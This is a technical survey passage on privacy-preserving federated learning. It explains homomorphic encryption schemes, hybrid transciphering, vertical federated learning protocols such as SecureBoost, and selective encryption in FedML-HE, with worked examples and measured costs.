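A ciphertext is the same size whether it is full or nearly empty. In the *FedML-HE* measurements (Jin, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a ciphertext with room for 4,096 numbers took 266 kilobytes, so a model with 101 parameters grew about 240-fold when encrypted, while models that filled many ciphertexts grew about 17-fold. *Privacy-Enhanced Zero-Order Federated Learning via xMK-CKKS over Wireless Channels* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which one 8-byte number becomes a ciphertext of 109 kilobytes with N = 4,096 and 446 kilobytes with N = 8,192.

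### From model weights to whole numbers

Paillier and BFV, like secret sharing, work on whole numbers, so clients must first convert their weights, a step called quantisation. In the prototype that Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025) describe in *Federated Learning*, each client limits its weights to between −α and α, multiplies them by 127/α and rounds. If α is 1, a weight of 0.25 becomes 32 and one of −0.3 becomes −38.

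BFV does its arithmetic on messages modulo a number t, here 65,537, so the client stores −38 as 65,499. Adding 32 gives 65,531. After decryption, clients read anything above half of t as negative, so 65,531 becomes −6. Dividing by 127 gives −0.047, close to the true sum of −0.05.

The modulus also limits how many clients can take part, because the server multiplies each weight by the client's number of training batches and the total across clients must stay below t. Correia and colleagues trained four clients per round with 63 batches each, and allowed 256 for each quantised weight. Since 256 × 63 × 4 = 64,512, a fifth client with the same amount of data would have exceeded the limit.

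A client can join several numbers into one long number before encrypting it with Paillier, which has no built-in packing. With three decimal digits for each, 12 and 30 become 012030, and 7 and 45 become 007045. The sum is 019075, which splits into 19 and 75. The spare digits stop one sum from carrying over into the next. Zhang and colleagues pack 100 gradient entries of 16 bits into each plaintext this way, with padding between them and two sign bits in each entry to reveal overflow.

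For this to work, all the clients must clip their gradients to the same range, which the server chooses. Gradients vary a lot between layers of a neural network, so each client first sends the server the range and number of gradient entries in each layer, unencrypted. The server uses these to estimate how the values are spread, then picks clipping thresholds that balance clipping errors against rounding errors. With 16-bit entries, the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested performed about as well as without encryption. With 8-bit entries, an image model's accuracy peaked at 71.5% instead of 74.0%.

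CKKS accepts fractions because encoding multiplies them by Δ and the result is approximate anyway. If Δ is too small, the noise swamps the weights, and if it is too large, the ciphertexts grow. Saengtong, Sinthong and Rattanavipanon (2026), in *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning*, tested different values of Δ on three models with three clients. A Δ of 18 bits ruined accuracy. With 22 bits, many of the models lost more than a percentage point, and in longer runs the accuracy of two of them began to fall after 10 and 25 rounds, possibly because noise built up from one round to the next. From 26 bits upwards, accuracy matched unencrypted training.

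### One round, and who holds which key

In the standard protocol all the clients share one pair of keys. Saengtong and colleagues describe a version for between 2 and 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals:

1. **Key setup.** The server picks a client as leader, or the parties rely on a trusted third party. The leader generates a public key, a secret key and an evaluation key, which supports multiplication. Every client receives all three. The server receives the public key and the evaluation key, but never the secret key.
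2. **Starting model.** The server encrypts a starting model with the public key and sends it to the clients.
3. **Local training.** Each client decrypts the model with the secret key and trains it on its own records, without any cryptography.
4. **Encryption.** The client arranges its new parameters in one long list, splits the list into blocks of up to 4,096, and encodes and encrypts each block with the public key. It sends the ciphertexts to the server, along with its number of training examples, which it does not encrypt.
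5. **Weighted addition.** The server works out each client's share of the total number of examples, multiplies that client's ciphertexts by it, and adds the results. It cannot decrypt either the updates or their average.
6. **Return.** The server sends the encrypted average to the clients.
7. **Decryption.** Each client decrypts the average with the secret key and begins the next round.

In the earlier federated averaging example, each of the three hospitals would decrypt the result to about 2.3, and the server would see none of the numbers.

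The server still learns who took part, how large the model is and how many examples each client has. The leader has to be trustworthy, since it generates the secret key. Because every client holds that key, Saengtong and colleagues also assume that all clients are honest and do not collude with the server, and that secure connections protect the ciphertexts in transit.

In some systems the server applies the weights, and in others the clients do. When the server applies them in CKKS, a weight such as 0.3 has to be scaled by Δ too, so the product is scaled by Δ². The server removes one factor of Δ by dividing by a prime close to Δ, a step called rescaling, which requires a larger ciphertext modulus. Jin and colleagues note that NVIDIA's FLARE software avoids this multiplication by having each client weight its own parameters before encrypting them. This is faster, but the clients then have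 to know their weights, which the server may not want to disclose.

BFV cannot divide, so in Correia and colleagues' system the server returns the sum of the weighted updates, and each client decrypts the sum and divides it by the total number of examples. Correia and colleagues mention that this could be a privacy problem.

In the system that Zhang and colleagues studied, clients encrypt gradients instead of weights, and each client keeps its own copy of the model. The leader creates the starting model, so the server never sees any version of it. Clients can also use training methods such as Adam, which use the decrypted gradients to adjust the size of each step. If the server applied encrypted gradients to an encrypted model, it could use only plain gradient descent.

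### How this compares with masking

Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa (2026), in *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, suggest that masking protocols reveal the sum to the server because secure aggregation began in wireless sensor networks, where a central party collected the total and the sensors never saw it. In federated learning, the clients need the result and the server only has to coordinate, so revealing the sum to the server in every round adds a leak that training does not require.

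Hiding the sum from the server matters most when organisations rent the server from an outside company. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model trained by banks or hospitals should go only to them, not to the cloud provider that runs the server. But a phone maker that wants the finished model for itself gains little from this. A server that cannot read the model cannot test it either, so in Correia and colleagues' system, clients test each new model on their own data and report the accuracy.

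Homomorphic encryption also requires less coordination than the 2017 masking protocol. Each client encrypts under a shared public key without waiting for the others, and the server adds whichever ciphertexts arrive, so it needs no recovery step when a client drops out. A client's work does not grow with the number of participants, although the server has more ciphertexts to add. Newer masking protocols such as OPA have reduced this advantage because they need only one message per client.

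Masked updates are much smaller than encrypted ones. With 1,024 clients and a million 16-bit entries, the 2017 masking protocol needs about 3.5 bytes of traffic per entry, while a full ciphertext in Jin and colleagues' measurements takes about 66 bytes per parameter.

### Measured costs

The measurements below cover different things. Zhang and colleagues timed one complete training step and counted all traffic between the server and nine clients on three continents. Jin and colleagues timed one encrypted aggregation for three clients and reported the size of one encrypted model. Saengtong and colleagues simulated three clients on one desktop computer and reported how long one client spends encrypting and decrypting in a round, and how much data it sends and receives.

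| Study | Scheme | Parameters | Processor | Time | Data (unencrypted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | Paillier | 4.02 million | 16 virtual CPUs per client | 8,778 s | 44.1 GB (276 MB) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | Paillier, 100 entries per ciphertext | 4.02 million | 16 virtual CPUs per client | 95 s | 0.45 GB (276 MB) |
| Jin and colleagues, 2023 | CKKS | 25.6 million | Intel i7-7700 | 47 s | 1.58 GB (98 MB) |
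| Jin and colleagues, 2023 | CKKS | 109 million | Intel i7-7700 | 137 s | 6.78 GB (418 MB) |
| Jin and colleagues, 2023 | CKKS | 6.74 billion | Intel i7-7700 | 13,067 s | 417 GB (13.5 GB) |
| Saengtong and colleagues, 2026 | CKKS | 30,200 | Intel i7-11700K | 0.04 s | under 2.5 MB (0.24 MB) |
| Saengtong and colleagues, 2026 | CKKS | 6.6 million | Intel i7-11700K | 7.5 s | 257–468 MB (53 MB) |

Zhang and colleagues projected that fully training an image model with 1.25 million parameters under Paillier encryption without packing would take 9,496 hours, more than a year, and cost about $83,600 in cloud fees. Packing would reduce this to 131 hours and about $1,160, while training without encryption would take 34 hours. Their contacts at WeBank, the Chinese bank behind the FATE federated learning software, said that encrypting gradients was impractical for most of the bank's applications at the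 time.

CKKS encrypts each number much faster than Paillier. Paillier took about 1.3 milliseconds per number in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, while CKKS took about a microsecond per parameter for the 6.6-million-parameter model in the 2026 tests. The tests used different hardware, and packing 100 entries into each Paillier ciphertext would close much of the gap. The comparison favors Paillier in one respect, because a 2,048-bit key is somewhat weaker than the 128-bit security level that Saengtong and colleagues used, which would take an attacker about 2¹²⁸ operations to break.

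A few seconds of encryption matter less when training takes longer. For the 6.6-million-parameter model, which recognises handwriting, encryption and decryption took 82% of a client's time in each round, because training took only 1.3 seconds. For the 30,200-parameter model, which detects smiles in photographs, they took 1.6%. Sending fewer parameters also reduces encryption time. With FedPer, in which each client keeps the last layer of its model private, clients shared only about 3.4% of the handwriting model's parameters, and encryption and decryption took 0.06 seconds.

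The size of the ciphertexts depends on the settings. Saengtong and colleagues found that traffic for the handwriting model ranged from about five to nine times the unencrypted amount, and they recommend settings near the lower end, with a Δ of 26 bits. Jin and colleagues measured about 17 times the unencrypted size with a Δ of 52 bits. On a slow connection, sending the ciphertexts takes up most of the round. Jin and colleagues had a bandwidth of 15.6 megabytes per second between data centres in the western United States and northern Europe. At that speed, the 1.58-gigabyte ciphertexts would take over 100 seconds each way, compared with about 6 seconds for the unencrypted model. The largest model in the table, Meta's Llama 2, is 417 gigabytes when encrypted and would take more than seven hours.

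Specialised hardware can reduce the computing time. *FedBit* (2025) reports that a round of training an image model on the CIFAR-10 dataset took each client 21.3 seconds with encryption on an ordinary processor and 9.3 seconds with an accelerator. The accelerator cut encryption's share of the round from 52% to 4.5%. Simpler encryption schemes can also reduce the overhead. *FLASHE* (2021) uses a symmetric scheme that supports only addition, and reports at most 6% extra training time and no extra traffic.

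### Hybrid encryption

Small devices may struggle to encrypt with BFV or CKKS and to upload the large ciphertexts. Hybrid homomorphic encryption moves most of this work to the server. The client encrypts its update with a symmetric cipher, which is fast and uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and the server converts the result into a homomorphic ciphertext without seeing the update. *Bidirectional Biometric Authentication Using Transciphering and (T)FHE* (2025) credits this idea, known as transciphering, to Naehrig and colleagues.

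*A Privacy-Centric Approach* (Nguyen, Khan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses a cipher called Rubato, which works much like masking. The client expands its symmetric key into a long list of random-looking numbers, the keystream, and adds it to the scaled update. The server holds a homomorphic encryption of the symmetric key, which it uses to compute an encryption of the keystream. It then subtracts the encrypted keystream from what the client sent.

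Suppose a client's update is 12 and the keystream is 40, with arithmetic done modulo 101. The client sends their sum, 52. The server computes an encryption of 40 and subtracts it from 52, which leaves an encryption of 12. It can then add the clients' encrypted updates as in the standard protocol.

Generating the keystream under encryption takes a lot of computation because it involves many multiplications of encrypted numbers. Ordinary ciphers such as AES require long chains of these multiplications, so cryptographers have designed ciphers with shorter chains, including Rubato and PASTA.

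Correia and colleagues combined PASTA with BFV. A trusted authority gives each client its own symmetric key and gives all of them the same BFV key pair, while the server gets only the BFV public and evaluation keys. They trained a network with about 8,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, with 12 clients, on Google's Colab cloud service. Accuracy reached 97.6%, compared with 98.0% for BFV alone and 98.9% without encryption. A client's total time per round fell from 17.9 to 12.5 seconds, 10.7 of which were spent on training.

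They also report that each client uploaded over 2,000 times less data than with BFV alone. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because with their settings one packed BFV ciphertext can hold 16,384 numbers, enough for the whole model. A follow-up, *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (Costa, Correia and colleagues, 2026), puts the hybrid upload at about 1.79 megabytes per client, nearly all of it the BFV encryption of the symmetric key. A packed BFV upload would be about the same size, which suggests that the BFV-only version in the original comparison put few numbers into each ciphertext. Hybrid encryption should save more with larger models, because the encrypted key stays the same size.

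However, larger models also mean more work for the server. Converting one client's 8,000 parameters took 1,451 seconds, or about 1.6 hours for a round with four clients. Adding up the updates with BFV alone took less than a tenth of a second. Correia and colleagues found that the conversion time grows in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, converting a model with a million parameters would take about 50 hours per client per round, although the server could convert several blocks or clients in parallel.

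Nguyen and colleagues' system, which used Rubato and CKKS, was about 115 times faster per parameter. With three clients and a network of about 25,400 parameters, the server needed 39.8 seconds per client on an Apple laptop with an M4 Max chip. The client's encryption took 0.008 seconds, after 0.55 seconds of preparing the keystream in advance. The faster computer accounts for some of the difference, but the cipher and homomorphic scheme probably matter too.

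Hybrid encryption shrinks only the upload. The server's result is still an ordinary homomorphic ciphertext, and every client has to download it. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, each client uploaded about 1 megabyte, but the encrypted average was 16.8 megabytes.

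## Combining partial updates in vertical federated learning

Secure aggregation works when every client can train the whole model on its own records, because the server then only has to average the results. In vertical federated learning no party can do that. Suppose a bank wants to predict which customers will default on a loan. It knows their incomes and which of them defaulted in the past, while a shop knows what the same people buy. A simple model gives each customer a score:

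score = a·x + b·z

Here x is the bank's data about the customer, z is the shop's data, and a and b are the weights that training has to find. Each training step compares the score with the label, which records whether the customer defaulted, and adjusts both weights according to the error. The bank cannot compute the score without b·z, and the shop lacks both a·x and the label, so neither can compute a gradient alone. Averaging the weights would not help, because the mean of a weight for income and a weight for grocery spending would not be a suitable weight for either.

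Neural networks have the same problem. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each party runs its own network on its columns and sends the output to a server, whose model combines the outputs into a prediction. The server then sends each party information about how the error depends on that party's output, which the party uses to train its network. Without protection, these partial results leak information about the data and the labels.

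### Matching the records

Before training, the parties must line up their rows so that, for example, row 5 at a bank and row 5 at a shop describe the same person. Many systems use private set intersection, which reveals only the records the parties have in common. That overlap can itself be sensitive, since a match with a hospital's files reveals to the partner that the person is a patient there. Exact matching also fails when names contain typing errors. *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data* (Hardy, Henecka and colleagues, 2017) cites a census operation in which exact matching would have missed a quarter of the true matches.

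Their own protocol adds a third party, the coordinator, to deal with both problems. The bank and the shop each turn a customer's name, birth date and similar details into a code. They split each entry into short overlapping pieces, use a hash function to assign each piece a position in a long row of zeros, and write a 1 there. Similar names produce similar codes. "Klara" contains the letter pairs kl, la, ar and ra, and "Clara" contains cl, la, ar and ra, so their codes share three of four 1s. The Dice coefficient measures the similarity as twice the number of shared 1s divided by the total number of 1s in both codes, here 6/8 or 0.75.

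The coordinator compares every code from the bank with every code from the shop and pairs the most similar ones. It tells each party how to reorder its rows and sends both an encrypted list of marks, 1 for a matched row and 0 for an unmatched one. The coordinator keeps the key, so neither the bank nor the shop learns which customers they share.

When the coordinator cuts the longer list to the length of the shorter one, the owner of the longer list can still infer that the dropped rows had no match. Attackers can also break the codes if the parties choose weak settings or include too few details about each person.

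### Logistic regression with three parties

Hardy and colleagues train a logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). They encrypt with Paillier, which can add hidden numbers and multiply them by known ones but cannot compute exponentials. They therefore replace the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, with an approximation. With a label y of 1 for a default and −1 for a repaid loan, and t = y × score, the approximation is

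log(1 + e^(−t)) ≈ log 2 − t/2 + t²/8

Its gradient needs only sums and products. For each customer it produces an error signal

r = ¼·score − ½·y = (¼·a·x − ½·y) + ¼·b·z

The bank can compute the bracket alone, and the shop can do the same for the last term. The gradient for any column is the average of r times the customer's value in that column. Hardy and colleagues also considered longer approximations. The fourth- and fifth-order versions can become negative, which makes them useless for minimising, and the sixth-order version added much more computation for no significant gain.

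One training step runs as follows:

1. The coordinator, which created the Paillier keys and gave the others the public one, sends the current weights to the bank.
2. The bank picks a batch of rows and computes its part of r for each. It multiplies each result by the row's encrypted mark, which turns unmatched rows into encryptions of zero, and sends the ciphertexts and the weights to the shop.
3. The shop computes its own part, multiplies it by the same marks and adds it to the bank's ciphertexts. It now holds r for every row in encrypted form. It multiplies each r by its own column values, adds up the products to get the encrypted gradient for its columns, and sends this to the bank together with the encrypted r values.
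4. The bank computes the encrypted gradient for its own columns in the same way and sends both gradients to the coordinator.
5. The coordinator decrypts the gradients and updates the weights.

The coordinator also periodically decrypts the loss on rows the parties kept out of training, and ends training when this loss stops falling.

Suppose the batch has two matched rows, each party has one column, and both weights are currently 0.4. The column values can be negative because the parties have rescaled them around zero.

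| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's value, x | 1 | 3 | Bank |
| Label, y | 1 | −1 | Bank |
| Shop's value, z | 2 | −1 | Shop |
| Bank's part, ¼·a·x − ½·y | −0.4 | 0.8 | Bank |
| Shop's part, ¼·b·z | 0.2 | −0.1 | Shop |
| Error signal, r | −0.2 | 0.7 | Nobody |

The shop computes 2 × (−0.2) + (−1) × 0.7 = −1.1 under encryption, and the bank computes 1 × (−0.2) + 3 × 0.7 = 1.9. The coordinator decrypts both results and divides each by 2, the number of rows, which gives gradients of 0.95 for the bank's weight and −0.55 for the shop's. With a learning rate of 0.1, the bank's weight falls to 0.305 and the shop's rises to 0.455. The first customer's score rises from 1.2 to 1.215 and the second's falls from 0.8 to 0.46, so both move towards the correct label. The exact logistic loss would have given error signals of −0.23 and 0.69, close to the −0.2 and 0.7 in the table.

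### What the three parties learn

The coordinator holds the only decryption key. If everyone follows the protocol, it receives no data about individual customers after the matching, but it sees every gradient and the whole model. The bank and the shop see them too, because Hardy and colleagues do not treat the model or its updates as private. The encrypted marks are the only mask in their protocol, and they hide which rows count but not the resulting gradient.

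If a batch contains only one matched row, that gradient reveals the customer's label, and a gradient of zero shows both parties that the batch contains no shared customers. The risk depends on how common matches are. If a third of the rows match, a random batch of 100 will practically never contain fewer than two matches. If one row in a thousand matches, about 90% of such batches contain none and 9% contain exactly one. The coordinator knows the number of matches, so it can calculate this probability beforehand and refuse to start if it is too high.

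The protocol also makes the rough size of every encrypted number public, because it stores each number as digits and an exponent and encrypts only the digits. Hardy and colleagues call this leak unnecessary and expect that using a fixed number of decimal places would remove it.

Later protocols hide the gradients from the coordinator. In the linear regression protocol in *Federated Machine Learning* (2019), each party adds an encrypted random number, called a mask, to its encrypted gradient before sending it for decryption. In the example, the bank might add 52.3 to its gradient of 1.9. The coordinator would decrypt the sum, 54.2, and send it back, and the bank would subtract 52.3. Real masks come from a far larger range. Each party learns only its own gradient and keeps its weights private. *PackVFL* (2024), which packs many values into each ciphertext to speed up training, uses the same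 kind of mask.

Masks protect only what the parties send for decryption. The coordinator's key could still decrypt the ciphertexts that the bank and the shop exchange, so the protocol is safe only if the coordinator does not collude with either of them. The coordinator may also take part once the model is in use. According to Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, an attacker who controls the coordinator in a standard vertical system would have the gradients, the loss and each party's partial output for every prediction.

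### Accuracy and running time

Hardy and colleagues tested their system on about 160,000 loan records, with 12 columns split equally between two parties. They added invented names and other personal details, including typing errors, and their matching paired about 1% of the customers wrongly. They compared the result with ordinary logistic regression on perfectly matched, pooled data. Both methods had an AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter) of 80.3 to 80.4%, whether the parties shared a third, two thirds or all of their customers. Accuracy also agreed to within 0.1 percentage points, at about 88.6%, but accuracy is less informative here because 93% of the test customers belonged to one class, so a model that always chose that class would have been more accurate.

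In a separate test without encryption on nine public datasets, accuracy and AUC with the approximated loss stayed within 1.8 points of those with the exact loss. Hardy and colleagues also proved limits on the damage from matching records to the wrong customers. The damage is smaller when two mixed-up customers have the same label, because labels appear in the approximated gradient only in a sum of label times data. Swapping the shop's rows for two defaulters leaves that sum unchanged.

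Encryption made training about 100 times slower. On cloud machines with 16 cores, one pass through a few million rows took hours, as did matching two files of 10 million rows each. For a million rows, 100 columns and batches of 100, one pass requires about 1 gigabyte of traffic. These tests used a 1,024-bit Paillier key, and a 2,048-bit key would double the traffic and slow the computation further.

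### Training without a coordinator

In *Parallel Distributed Logistic Regression for Vertical Federated Learning without Third-Party Coordinator* (2019), Yang, Ren and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu give two reasons for removing the coordinator. Two companies, such as a bank and a shop, may not find a third party they both trust, and a third party adds another place where data could leak. In their protocol, the party with the labels creates the keys and keeps the private one.

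With the same two customers, the shop sends the bank its partial scores, 0.8 and −0.4, unencrypted. The bank adds its own, 0.4 and 1.2, to get full scores of 1.2 and 0.8. Because it can read these, it can compute the exact probabilities, 0.77 and 0.69, without an approximation. It subtracts them from the labels (1 and 0), encrypts the differences, called residuals, and sends them to the shop. The shop multiplies the encrypted residuals by its own values and adds the products to get its encrypted gradient. It then adds a random mask, the bank decrypts the masked gradient, and the shop removes the mask. The resulting gradient is −0.58, compared with −0.55 using the approximation.

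The bank learns more than the coordinator did, because it sees the shop's partial score for every customer in every round. Yang and colleagues calculated when this becomes dangerous. If there are n customers and the shop has m columns, each round gives the bank n new equations about the shop's data but only m new unknowns, the updated weights. The bank has enough equations after nm/(n − m) rounds, provided n is larger than m. With 10,000 customers and 10 columns, that takes only 11 rounds. Having enough equations is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the bank can recover all the data. For example, swapping two of the shop's columns along with their weights would leave every score the same, so the bank cannot tell from the scores alone which column is which.

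The shop can learn the labels in the opposite situation, when it has at least as many columns as there are customers in the calculation. Its gradient gives it m equations about n residuals, so it can then solve for the residuals. A positive residual means that the customer defaulted. Yang and colleagues show that the shop can sometimes use the residuals to work out the bank's data as well. They conclude that the protocol is secure in practice if the parties check these limits carefully. *Federated Machine Learning* relies on a similar condition, that the parties have many more customers than columns.

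Yang and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.95 for classifying images of handwritten digits as odd or even, and 0.89 on a larger dataset with 181,395 rows and 105,354 columns. They did not compare these results with those of a model trained on pooled data, but they described the running time as comparable to that of ordinary logistic regression.

*EFMVFL* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) also removes the third party, by combining homomorphic encryption with secret sharing. It works for more than two parties and covers both logistic regression and Poisson regression, which predicts counts.

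### Boosted trees

Banks often use boosted decision trees instead of linear models. Each tree sorts customers by a series of questions, such as whether they spend more than a certain amount, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. *SecureBoost* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2019) adapts the popular XGBoost method to vertical data and is part of WeBank's FATE software. The party with the labels, called the active party, holds the Paillier key, and the passive parties hold only columns.

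To choose a question, XGBoost needs two numbers for each customer. For a yes-or-no label, these are g, the current prediction minus the label, and h, the prediction times one minus the prediction. It adds them up for the customers on each side of a possible split and calculates

gain = ½ · [G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − G² / (H + λ)] − γ

G and H are the sums of g and h over all customers. L and R are the left and right sides of the split, and λ and γ are constants that discourage overly complex trees. Because g would reveal the labels, the active party encrypts g and h before sending them to the passive parties. Each passive party groups the customers into ranges by the values in its own columns, adds up the ciphertexts in each range, and returns the sums. The active party decrypts these and picks the split with the highest gain.

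Suppose a bank has four customers, two of whom defaulted, and every prediction starts at 0.5. The defaulters have g = −0.5, the others have g = 0.5, and h is 0.25 for all four. If one of the shop's spending thresholds separates the defaulters from the rest, the defaulters' side has G = −1, the other side has G = 1, and both have H = 0.5. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, the gain is ½ × (1/1.5 + 1/1.5) = 0.67. A threshold that leaves one defaulter on each side has a gain of zero.

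When one of the shop's thresholds gives the best split, the shop stores it in a private table and tells the bank which customers go left. The bank records only that the shop handles this split and the entry's number in that table. To use the finished tree on a new customer, the bank asks each party in turn which way the customer goes.

The sums are exact, so SecureBoost builds the same trees as XGBoost would from pooled data. In a test on a public credit dataset with 30,000 customers, its training error fell along nearly the same curve as that of ordinary boosted trees. The time to build each tree grew almost in proportion to the tree's depth. However, the tests used a 512-bit Paillier key. Researchers first factored a number of that length in 1999, and the longer key needed for security would make the system much slower. *SecureBoost+* (2021) reports a substantially faster version for large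 datasets, and *Secure Federated XGBoost with CUDA-accelerated Homomorphic Encryption via NVIDIA FLARE* (2025) runs the same protocol's encryption on graphics processors.

The security section of *SecureBoost* describes several leaks, although the abstract states that the system "reveals no information of each private data provider". The active party learns which customers fall on each side of every split, including splits on other parties' columns, and sees the decrypted sums for every candidate split. Cheng and colleagues say a secure comparison protocol could hide the sums for all but the best split, but would make training much slower.

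The passive parties get clues to the labels because customers who end up in the same leaf (an end node of a tree) often have the same label. A leaf's value in the first tree even reveals the share of defaulters in it. If predictions start at 0.5 and the leaf's value is 1.2, that share is about 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 80%.

Cheng and colleagues therefore propose that the active party build the first tree from its own columns and keep the leaf values to itself. Passive parties then see only later trees, which fit what the first tree left unexplained. Between the first tree and the second, the average share of the majority label in a leaf fell from 81% to 67% in a credit dataset with 150,000 customers, and from 72% to 64% in one with 30,000. AUC hardly changed, at 0.842 instead of 0.846 on the larger dataset and 0.768 instead of 0.770 on the smaller. Cheng and colleagues consider this safe, although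 a group in which two thirds of the customers share a label still gives a passive party some information about their labels. *Guard-GBDT* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2025) still lists SecureBoost as a system that may leak labels.

### Systems without a decryption key

Recent systems replace most or all of the homomorphic encryption with secret sharing. In Guard-GBDT, Song and colleagues' own system for boosted trees, two parties hold additive shares of g, h and the leaf values, and neither has a key that reveals them. The parties compare values using function secret sharing, which splits a function into two pieces. Each party evaluates its piece and gets a share of the answer.

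Guard-GBDT gets most of its speed by avoiding operations that are slow on shared values. It uses lookup tables in place of the exponentials and the divisions for leaf values, and it compares splits with a new formula that needs no division. The parties also send less data. Each gradient g lies between −1 and 1, and only its sign and 16 fractional bits matter, so Guard-GBDT sends 18 bits, whereas earlier systems typically store g as a 64-bit number and mask all of it.

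Song and colleagues report that, on a simulated local network, it trained up to 12.2 times as fast as HEP-XGB, a 2021 system that uses homomorphic encryption, and up to 2.7 times as fast as SiGBDT, a 2024 system based on secret sharing. On a simulated long-distance connection, the speedups were up to 8.2 and 2.7 times. (The abstract swaps the two systems' figures, which fits poorly with the higher overhead that the paper calculates for HEP-XGB.) Accuracy stayed within 1 to 2% of ordinary XGBoost.

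The two parties still learn the shape of each tree and which of them owns each question, and the owner learns the question itself. Guard-GBDT also brings back a third party in a smaller role. This third party generates random numbers for the other two in advance and never receives their data, but it must not collude with either of them.

Jin, Rachuri and colleagues at Visa extended the approach to neural networks. Each party runs its own network without cryptography and splits the output into shares for three servers. The party with the labels splits those into shares too. The servers train the final part of the model on the shares. If the parties keep their own networks fixed, they need to upload their outputs only once, and the servers reuse the shares in every pass through the data.

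The servers also add the noise for differential privacy while the gradients are still in shares. Vertical data makes this harder. Training usually needs less noise if nobody knows which records are in a batch, but all the parties know the order of the rows after matching. The servers can secretly shuffle the shared rows before each pass, which takes a long time with large datasets, or they can leave the rows in order and add noise that is correlated from one step to the next.

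To train its own network as well, each party needs to know how the error depends on its output for every customer. Publishing those values would leak too much, and adding enough noise to hide each one would make them useless. Instead, the servers release one noisy gradient for the whole batch, and each party estimates the separate values from it by solving a system of linear equations.

In the tests, two parties each held part of every image in two public collections, one of objects and one of handwritten letters. Each party used a ResNet-18 network, and the servers trained a single layer. Jin, Rachuri and colleagues had judged it infeasible to train a network of this size entirely under MPC. They report much higher accuracy than methods in which each party adds its own noise, and a further gain when the parties also trained parts of their own networks. They measured the cryptographic part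 on one laptop with simulated network delays, so speeds could differ between separate organisations. No party or server holds a decryption key, but any two of the three servers could combine their shares and read every party's outputs and the labels.

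## Encrypting only part of each update

Full encryption makes an update many times larger, and selective encryption reduces this by leaving the less revealing entries readable.

The clients first agree on a mask M, a list with a 1 for each parameter they will encrypt and a 0 for each of the others. In FedML-HE, the system that Jin and colleagues built, the server then computes

[W] = Σᵢ αᵢ · Enc(M ⊙ Wᵢ) + Σᵢ αᵢ · (1 − M) ⊙ Wᵢ

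Here Wᵢ is client i's update, αᵢ is its weight in the average, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The first sum uses ciphertexts and the second uses ordinary numbers. Suppose two clients have equal weight and the mask selects the first and last of four parameters:

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Client A | 2 (encrypted) | 5 | 1 | 4 (encrypted) |
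| Client B | 6 (encrypted) | 3 | 3 | 8 (encrypted) |
| Average | 4 (encrypted) | 4 | 2 | 6 (encrypted) |

The clients decrypt the first and last averages and then have the whole new model. The server can read the two middle columns, including each client's own values, and the same part of the finished model. A bank that encrypts 10% of its parameters therefore shows the company running the server the other 90% in every round.

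### How FedML-HE chooses the entries

The most direct way to find the revealing entries would be to attack the model with different masks, but that can take much longer than training. Jin and colleagues use a score called sensitivity instead. For parameter m and K training examples, it is

sₘ = (1/K) · Σₖ | ∂/∂yₖ (∂ℓ/∂wₘ) |

where ℓ is the loss, wₘ is the parameter and yₖ is the true label of example k. The inner derivative is the ordinary gradient entry. The outer one measures how much that entry would change if the label changed slightly.

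For a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has half the squared error as its loss, the gradient entry for w₁ is (prediction − y) · x₁, so its sensitivity is |x₁|. If a person has x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 3, the sensitivities are 0.1 and 3, and the client would encrypt the entry for w₂ first.

Clients with different data get different scores, so they need to settle on one mask:

1. Before training, each client scores every parameter on its own data, encrypts the scores and sends them to the server.
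2. The server adds up the encrypted scores, using the same weights as for the updates.
3. The parameters with the highest totals, up to a chosen share p, get a 1 in the mask.
4. The clients, who by default all hold the same decryption key, decrypt the mask and use it throughout training.

In the published algorithm, the server performs step 3 on encrypted scores. CKKS can add and multiply but cannot directly compare two numbers, so it would be simpler for the clients to decrypt the totals and pick the highest themselves.

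### What FedML-HE's tests found

Jin and colleagues tested the mask on LeNet, a small image network, against Deep Leakage from Gradients, a 2019 attack that searches for an image whose gradient matches the client's. They attacked each setting ten times and kept the best reconstruction. Encrypting the most sensitive 10% of parameters stopped the attack, while 42.5% had to be encrypted when parameters were chosen at random. On BERT, a language model with about 109 million parameters, encrypting the most sensitive 30% protected the text better than encrypting a random 75%. As a general rule, they suggest encrypting the most sensitive 30% plus the first and last layers.

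They also measured the cost for an image model with 86 million parameters:

| Share encrypted | Aggregation time | Size of one update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 s | 330 MB |
| 10% | 30.9 s | 844 MB |
| 30% | 50.3 s | 1.83 GB |
| 50% | 70.2 s | 2.83 GB |
| All | 112.5 s | 5.35 GB |

Encrypting the recommended 30% of parameters makes aggregation take less than half as long as full encryption does, and the update is about a third of the size. These savings are much smaller than the headline reductions in overhead, which are roughly 10-fold for the image model ResNet-50 and up to 40-fold for BERT. The ResNet-50 test combined a 30% mask with DoubleSqueeze, a method for compressing updates. For BERT, an unencrypted update would be only about 17 times smaller than a fully encrypted one. If the 40-fold figure refers to total overhead, much of the reduction must come from sending fewer parameters.

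### Other criteria and stronger attacks

Gu and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on FedML-HE, later compared sensitivity with three simpler criteria: the size of the gradient entry, the size of the weight, and the size of their product. Their tests favored the attacker. Each gradient came from a single example, and the attacker knew the example's label and which entries were encrypted, so it could ignore those entries.

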